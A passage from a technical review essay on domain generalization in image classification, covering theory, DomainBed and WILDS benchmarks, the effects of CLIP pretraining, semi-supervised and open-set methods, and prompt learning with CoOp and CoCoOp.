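Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make an assumption about features instead. They measure how much a feature varies across domains and how well it separates the classes, which they call its informativeness. They assume that an "expansion function" limits how much more an informative feature can vary across all domains than across the source domains. If the limit is five times the source variation, a feature that varies by 0.02 across photos, paintings and cartoons varies by at most 0.10 once sketches are included. The limit is hard to know because the source data don't show whether a cue such as a giraffe's brown patches will vanish in sketches.

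To see how much any method could improve on ERM, Gouk and colleagues also compared ERM's worst-case error with the lowest worst-case error any algorithm could achieve. They did this in three settings where the rule linking inputs to labels stays fixed. The first assumes nothing else, the second also limits the distance between domains, and the third instead requires all domains to cover the same range of inputs. In each setting, the two errors shrink at the same rate as data and domains increase. More recently, *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) also found that ERM is nearly optimal under some conditions. These results concern the hardest problems in a class, so a method can still beat ERM on a particular problem by using knowledge that happens to be right for it.

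### How researchers score and tune models

The datasets in the survey range from 116 prostate scans to more than five million faces, and from two domains to 1,888. Researchers usually hold one domain out of training and test on it. On PACS, they do this four times, training on three styles and testing on the remaining one.

They then report either the average over the four targets or the worst of the four, and the choice can change the ranking. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported ERM scores of 88.1% on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches. ERM's average of 85.7% beat the previous best of 84.5%, but the earlier method's worst score was slightly higher, at 78.6% compared with 78.0% for ERM. A hospital that will use a system on one unfamiliar scanner may care more about the worst score.

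Every method also has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the weight on an alignment penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them. If sketches are the target, they are:

- **Training-domain validation:** set aside some photos, paintings and cartoons, and pick the settings that score best on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation:** train on two of the three sources, test on the third, rotate, and pick the settings with the best average. Then retrain on all three.
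- **Test-domain validation:** pick the settings that score best on some labelled sketches. This breaks the rules of DG, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and use it only for comparison.

### Tuned ERM against specialized methods

Before 2020, papers used different networks and tuning procedures, and some did not explain how they had chosen their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, and ran ERM and eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. For each method and target they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. In total they trained 45,900 networks. These are the average accuracies over all seven datasets, in per cent:

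| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL (alignment of means and covariances) | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup (blends of two images and their labels) | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG (meta-learning) | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD (alignment) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN (adversarial alignment) | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
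| C-DANN (adversarial alignment within classes) | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO (more weight on the worst domain) | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than a point under any of the three procedures, and some did noticeably worse than ERM on individual datasets. On DomainNet, with training-domain validation, ERM scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and group DRO 33.7%.

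ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. This is weaker evidence, because they used strong augmentation, careful tuning and a larger network than most earlier papers did. They say that other methods might improve as much under the same conditions.

The coloured-digit dataset is a large exception to the averages. Colour predicts the label in two of its domains, but the relationship is reversed in the third. IRM was designed for this situation, and under test-domain validation it scored 70.2% to ERM's 58.5%. Under training-domain validation both scored about 52%, because settings that exploit colour score best on the source data. IRM could find a better solution, but identifying the settings that produced it required labelled target data.

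The same dataset explains most of the apparent advantage of training-domain over leave-one-domain-out validation. For ERM, the gap is 3.2 points over all seven datasets but only 0.8 over the other six. Li, Gouk and Hospedales found the opposite ranking. They argued that 20 trials are too few to tune a deep network, so they trained simple linear classifiers on fixed features, where one setting controls complexity and an exhaustive search takes little compute. Leave-one-domain-out validation did better in eight of their eleven comparisons and came within 0.2 points in the other three. On camera-trap images, it raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4%. It also tended to choose simpler models, as their theory predicts. Leave-one-domain-out validation is probably the better choice for models that take little compute to tune.

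Zhou and colleagues obscure this disagreement. They write that regularized ERM with leave-one-domain-out validation is a strong baseline, and that this agrees with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 study does support ERM, but it favoured the other method of choosing settings.

### Does augmentation beat alignment and meta-learning?

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that alignment and meta-learning do worse than methods that directly augment the training data. They cite two papers for this, one of which introduces an augmentation method of Zhou's own. The other is about weight averaging, which adds no training data and which the survey lists under ensemble learning.

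DomainBed offers little support for this ranking. Mixup was the only specialized augmentation method of the nine, and its 67.1% is close to CORAL's 67.2% and MLDG's 66.8%. But every method in the study, including ERM, trained with random crops, colour changes and occasional greyscale on all but the two digit datasets. The strong ERM baseline therefore included ordinary augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not run it without augmentation, so their results do not measure how much augmentation contributed.

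Elsewhere the survey reports that specialized methods often perform about as well as ERM when researchers use larger networks and tune them thoroughly. This is hard to reconcile with a clear ranking of the specialized methods. The evidence supports ordinary augmentation as a sensible default, but not the claim that augmentation methods as a group outperform the alternatives.

### Hospitals, camera traps and satellites

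Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned some of their own datasets because anyone who needed to classify cartoons could collect and label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals or driving scenes from different cities as more realistic tests.

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets, of which domain generalization researchers have mostly used three. These contain 455,954 images for cancer detection from five hospitals, 203,029 animal pictures from 323 camera traps, and 523,846 satellite images in 80 domains defined by time and region. The differences between domains come from how people collected the data, and some of the datasets are scored on worst-case performance.

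WILDS also fits the theory better, because it is much easier to regard camera traps as a sample from a population than photo, painting and cartoon. If all 323 camera traps were available for training, the last term in the bound by Li, Gouk and Hospedales would fall to about 0.23, from 2.35 with three domains. Five hospitals are still far too few for the bound to be informative, so realistic images alone do not solve the shortage of domains.

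DomainBed includes a smaller camera-trap dataset, Terra Incognita, with 24,788 images from four locations. A camera trap stays in one place, so a network can learn to associate an animal with the background. Under training-domain validation, the nine methods scored between 46.1% and 49.3%, with ERM at 47.2%. ERM scored 85.7% on PACS, which has a similar number of domains, so generalizing across field locations can be much harder than generalizing across artistic styles.

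### What the models had already seen

The networks in these tests are usually pretrained on other data. In 2020, most were pretrained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs. Many newer DG methods start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions on hundreds of millions of examples from the web. The web contains many drawings, so CLIP may have been trained on sketches even when the source domains include none.

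Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They labelled thousands of web images by hand as natural images or renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained a classifier to sort about 200 million more. At least 7.9% of these, or roughly 16 million, were renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, with and without renditions, and removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

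| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 41 million natural and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The two training sets are the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize from photos to drawings comes from training on drawings. Natural images helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The relative loss from leaving renditions out was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so scale alone is less likely to remove it.

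Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied how pretraining affects DG methods. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely a CLIP model matched each test image with the text of its correct label. They removed images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They divided the rest into well-matched and poorly matched images, then trained DG methods from the same CLIP model on five DomainBed datasets.

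| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

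ERM no longer matches the best methods here. It does worse than the CLIP model it started from, so ordinary training on the source domains destroyed some of what the model had already learned. MIRO and CLIPood, which are designed to keep the model close to the original, do far better than ERM. CORAL, an alignment method, still does no better than ERM. These results do not contradict the theory of Gouk and colleagues, whose limits apply to what an algorithm can learn from the source domains. MIRO and CLIPood also preserve what the model learned from other data.

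Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining rather than learning new general features. CLIPood's drop from 84.7% to 57.1% overstates the evidence for this, because poorly matched images are also harder for a model trained on the target domain. CLIPood's shortfall relative to that model grows from 6.3 points to 18.7, or from 0.4 to 7.6 when Terra Incognita is excluded. A poor match also does not prove that similar images were missing from pretraining. Small objects in busy scenes also tended to score low, and similarity to the nearest pretraining image predicted accuracy only weakly.

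On PACS, the best methods now match a model trained on the target style, at 97.2%, so the benchmark can hardly measure further progress with such models. A large gap remains on the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita, where CLIPood scored 58.5% and a model trained on images from the target location scored 92.4%. On the poorly matched camera-trap images, the best DG method scored 24.9% and the model with target data scored 83.2%. The images therefore contain enough information to identify most of the animals, but the models did not learn to use it at a new location from either three source locations or web-scale pretraining.

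## The research directions it proposed and what followed

Zhou and colleagues wrote in the published survey that DG was "far from being solved", and the camera-trap results suggest that it still is. They end with twelve directions for future work, under three headings:

- **Model:** networks whose weights depend on the input, and normalization layers that adjust to a new domain.
- **Learning:** training without domain labels, synthesizing new domains, avoiding shortcuts (such as telling digits apart by colour), modelling the causes behind an image, using side information such as attributes, transfer learning, semi-supervised DG and open DG.
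- **Benchmarks:** source domains that arrive one after another, and heterogeneous domain shift, where the target differs from the sources in another way than they differ from each other.

Zhou and colleagues called methods that need no domain labels scarce and uncompetitive, but these methods have since caught up. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) presents one that beat every baseline on PACS and OfficeHome, even though most of those baselines used domain labels. OfficeHome contains about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Transfer learning has also done well, with MIRO and CLIPood both getting good results using CLIP.

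### Synthesizing new domains

Models generalize better when they are trained on more varied source domains, but nobody can collect every possible domain. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggested generating new ones, and noted that the early results left much room for improvement. Unlike those early generators, text-to-image models learn from far more than the source domains, so users can now request images of a giraffe, for example, in almost any style.

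*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tests this on DomainNet. The training set had only 20 real photographs for each of 345 classes, 6,900 in all, and an image generator added synthetic images from prompts such as "a sketch image of a giraffe". The added images improved accuracy both on photographs and on the other five styles. The gains varied, and quick drawings remained difficult, probably because the generator draws such simple lines poorly.

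These prompts name the target style. The classifier trains on no real sketches, but whoever wrote the prompt knew it would be tested on sketches, and DG assumes that the target domain is unknown during training. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) avoids this by using an image editor to make generic changes to the source photos, such as adding snow or rain, or changing the setting to night or a beach. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) also generates images with new conditions, then blends their features with those of the original images to create a continuous range between them.

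A deeper problem is where the new domains come from. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared two sources of extra training data for a classifier, images generated with Stable Diffusion and suitable real images retrieved from LAION-2B, the collection on which Stable Diffusion was trained. The real images did as well or better on every task. Geng and colleagues attributed this partly to visual flaws and wrong details in the generated images.

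Their tasks were ordinary image classification, so retrieval might not perform best on an unseen domain. But a generator that produces good sketches was trained on sketches, so using it brings outside data into training, much as starting from CLIP does. A fair comparison would give the other methods the same data.

### Learning from a few labels

Most DG methods assume that every source image has a label. Zhou and colleagues point out that unlabelled images are easier to obtain than labelled ones, and recommend semi-supervised DG, in which each source domain has a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Three of them, Zhou, Loy and Liu, had already introduced two benchmarks and a method for this in *Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization with Stochastic StyleMatch* (2021).

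StyleMatch builds on FixMatch, a method for learning from unlabelled images within one domain. FixMatch slightly alters an unlabelled image, for example by flipping it, and runs the network on the result. If the network is at least 95% confident that the image shows a dog, "dog" becomes the image's pseudo-label, and FixMatch trains the network to predict "dog" for a heavily distorted copy. Otherwise, it skips the image.

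StyleMatch adds a third copy, redrawn in the style of another source domain. For an unlabelled image $u$ with predicted probabilities $q(u)$ and pseudo-label $\hat{q}(u)$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{1}\big(\max q(u)\ge 0.95\big)\Big[\log p\big(\hat{q}(u)\,|\,T_{strong}(u)\big)+\log p\big(\hat{q}(u)\,|\,T_{style}(u)\big)\Big]$$

where $T_{strong}$ distorts the image and $T_{style}$ changes its style. The second addition is a classifier with some randomness in it. At each training step, the weights for each class come from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread the network learns. This makes the network less likely to become confident in wrong pseudo-labels when it has few true labels to learn from.

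The table gives average accuracy on the unseen style, with 5 or 10 labelled images per class in each source domain:

| Method | PACS, 5 labels | PACS, 10 labels | OfficeHome, 5 labels | OfficeHome, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, labelled images only | 54.8% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| FixMatch | 74.9% | 77.1% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| StyleMatch | 80.3% | 80.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| ERM, all images labelled | 79.5% | 79.5% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

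With 105 labels on PACS, StyleMatch beat ERM trained on all the labels, though this is less surprising because ERM did not have the same augmentation. With ten labels per class, StyleMatch was 9.2 points ahead on sketches and 5.9 points behind on photos. On OfficeHome, which has many more classes, it was well behind ERM trained on all the labels. Specialized DG methods that used only the labelled images hardly improved on ERM, and adding one of them to FixMatch helped little or made results worse.

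Progress since then has been slow. *SemAlign* (Fernando, Kailainathan and colleagues, 2026) compared StyleMatch with later methods on four datasets. Its method pulls image features towards CLIP's text features for the class names and learns from the images that FixMatch would skip. It averaged 59.9% accuracy with five labels per class, against 56.8% for StyleMatch, and 64.6% with ten labels, against 61.6%. Most of the improvement came from a dataset of digits. On the other three, the average gain over StyleMatch was only 0.7 points with five labels and 1.4 with ten.

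Fernando and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had judged such methods by the accuracy of their pseudo-labels, which a method can raise by accepting only easy images. If a method accepts 1,000 pseudo-labels and 95% are right, the network learns from 950 correct ones. If it accepts 3,000 and 90% are right, the network learns from 2,700. Several published methods produced fewer correct pseudo-labels than plain FixMatch.

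The setting itself is still growing. *Towards Multimodal Domain Generalization with Few Labels* (2026) extends it to examples that combine several kinds of input.

### Rejecting unknown classes

In open DG, a model must label anything outside the known classes "unknown", and the source domains may have different classes from each other. Zhou and colleagues took the problem from *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning* (Shu, Cao and colleagues, 2021), whose method is called DAML.

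DAML trains one network per source. Each source lacks some classes, so DAML compensates by blending features and labels of images from all the sources. Each network also learns from the other networks' predictions, and meta-learning favors updates that also improve performance on the other domains. At test time, DAML averages the networks' predictions before applying its confidence threshold.

Accuracy on the known classes is not enough to score such a system, since it could score well without ever rejecting anything. Shu and colleagues therefore also report the H-score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy $a$ on known classes and the accuracy $b$ on unknown ones:

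$$H=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A system that correctly classifies 90% of images from known classes but rejects only 10% of images from unknown classes has an H-score of 18%. On a version of PACS with different classes in each style, training one network on the pooled data gave an H-score of 44.8%, while DAML gave 51.9%.

As in ordinary DG, simpler methods performed almost as well as more complex ones. In *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization*, Noguchi and Shirakawa (2023) found the alignment methods CORAL and MMD competitive with DAML in several cases, though DAML remained ahead on most PACS targets. Adding DAML's blending to CORAL and MMD made them comparable to DAML with less computation.

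CLIP changed the results far more. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Finer the Better*, introduced SeeCLIP, which uses an image generator to make "unknown" training images that closely resemble the known classes. It also learns a text prompt for the unknown class. The table below averages each method's scores over their five datasets:

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | H-score |
|---|---|---|
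| DAML | 55.0% | 50.4% |
| CLIP without further training | 86.2% | 70.9% |
| CoOp (learned prompts) | 74.4% | 43.0% |
| CoCoOp (prompts that vary with the image) | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| ODG-CLIP | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| SeeCLIP | 97.1% | 95.7% |

Wang, Duan and colleagues report averages for the older methods that do not match those methods' scores on the five datasets. SeeCLIP's H-score is 4.8 points higher than that of ODG-CLIP, the previous best method, according to the reported averages, but only 2.3 points higher when calculated from the dataset scores.

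The 45-point gain over DAML in the table can't be credited to method alone, because DAML used a much smaller network pretrained on ImageNet. "Unknown" is also a weaker condition for CLIP. A guitar counts as unknown if it is missing from the source labels, even though CLIP's web data surely contain thousands of captioned guitars. The scores show that a model can separate the classes on its list from other things it has learned about, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles objects it has never encountered.

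*OSLoPrompt* (2025) reports that prompt-based CLIP methods still perform poorly when each class has only one labelled image or when the unknown objects resemble the known ones.

### A target that differs in a new way

In PACS, the sources and the target all differ from one another in style. Zhou and colleagues argue that real targets are less likely to follow this pattern. In one of their examples, the sources are photos, art and sketches, but the target contains images from new viewpoints. In another, the training digits differ in rotation, while the test digits differ in font or background.

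Suppose every horse in the three source styles is shown from the side. A network can then recognize horses by the outline of the neck and legs. Alignment will keep this feature because it is the same in all three styles and identifies horses well. MixStyle changes the colours and textures but not the outline, and meta-learning simulates only changes of style. Even leave-one-domain-out validation would give the network a good score. But a horse has a different outline when seen from above, so the network would fail to recognize it, and nothing in training would have revealed the problem.

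The usual theory does not help either. Heterogeneous shift exceeds the limit that Ye and colleagues place on how much a feature can vary in new domains. It is also hard to treat the target as another draw from the same distribution of domains when only the target contains new viewpoints.

Zhou and colleagues' claim that this setting "has never been brought up" is too strong. Theorists had already separated targets that are mixtures of the sources from those that are not. For example, the 2019 guarantee by Albuquerque and colleagues covers only mixtures. The claim was in the first preprint, and by the time the final version repeated it, Shu and colleagues had published a test close to this setting. Its sources were pictures of products from Amazon, a standard photo collection and computer-rendered images, and its targets were real photos, paintings, clip art and sketches from DomainNet. The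 survey cites this paper for open DG.

Compared with training on the pooled sources, DAML raised accuracy on known classes from 65.3% to 66.5% in real photos, from 44.3% to 47.8% in paintings, from 29.8% to 37.6% in clip art and from 27.6% to 34.5% in sketches. Both methods were much less accurate when the target was drawn or painted, a kind of difference missing from the sources. But sketches are harder to recognize anyway, and the experiment did not include a model trained on other drawings, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from each cause. Zhou and colleagues deserve credit for naming the problem, which Shu and colleagues had not set out to study.

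A controlled test would keep the target fixed and change only the sources. Researchers would train one network on three styles from one viewpoint and another on several viewpoints, using the same number of images for each, then test both on the same new viewpoint. The main 2025 and 2026 comparisons described above don't do this. They mostly hold out one style or collection at a time, as researchers did in 2021.

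### What the list left out

The third suggestion under "Model" in the first preprint was to try Transformers. These networks compare every part of an image with every other part, whereas convolutional networks build up from small neighbourhoods. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether this helped with unseen domains. They also noted that results on PACS with a standard small network had levelled off at about 85%, and called for new architectures. The published list omits Transformers, but the version of CLIP that SeeCLIP uses has them for both images and text.

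The larger omission is vision-language models. By 2025 these had enough research to fill a separate survey, *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*. Zhou began working on them early, and Zhou's *Publications* page lists two papers written with Jingkang Yang, Loy and Liu in 2022, the same year as *Domain Generalization: A Survey*. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* introduced CoOp, and *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* introduced CoCoOp. The 2022 survey cites both papers only in its discussion of zero-shot learning.

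CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The wording affects accuracy, and finding good wording by hand is slow. CoOp replaces the words around the class name with vectors that it learns from a few labelled images:

$$t_i=[v_1][v_2]\dots[v_M][\text{class}_i]$$

If $g$ turns this prompt into text features and $h$ turns an image $x$ into image features, the probability of class $i$ is

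$$p(i\,|\,x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(h(x),g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(h(x),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Training changes only the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_M$ and leaves CLIP itself as it was. CoCoOp adds a small network that adjusts these vectors for each image, which makes it a modest example of the survey's first direction, a model whose parameters depend on the input.

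Both papers tested whether the learned prompts still work under domain shift. Zhou, Yang, Loy and Liu trained them on ImageNet and tested them on four shifted versions: a newly collected test set, sketches, photos chosen because they fool classifiers, and renditions such as paintings and toys. This is single-source DG by the survey's definition, so the papers belonged in the main discussion.

Later comparisons are less favourable to CoOp and CoCoOp. In ordinary DG, where every class is known, Wang, Duan and colleagues found that CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp all averaged 83.5% over four datasets. Compared with CLIP, CoOp gained one to three points on three of the datasets and lost more than six on the fourth, a reduced version of DomainNet. In open DG, CoOp and CoCoOp both had far lower H-scores than CLIP had without further training. Prompts fitted to a fixed list of classes seem to make it harder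 to tell when an image belongs to none of them.

Zhou has since moved further towards models that combine vision and language. He is now an assistant professor at Hong Kong Baptist University. In the university's interview with him, *Meet Our Rising Stars*, he describes his goal as a general-purpose AI able to "see, reason, and act safely and reliably" in real situations that are hard to predict. He still wants models to generalize across domains with little human supervision. His group used reinforcement learning, without prepared worked examples, to train Visionary-R1 to analyse an image closely before reasoning about it. A later model, DualMindVLM, switches between quick and slow reasoning depending on the difficulty of the question. His main project is a system that can watch long videos and answer questions about them as they play. The group has early results on real-time interaction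 and reasoning, but is still working on how much of the past the system should remember.
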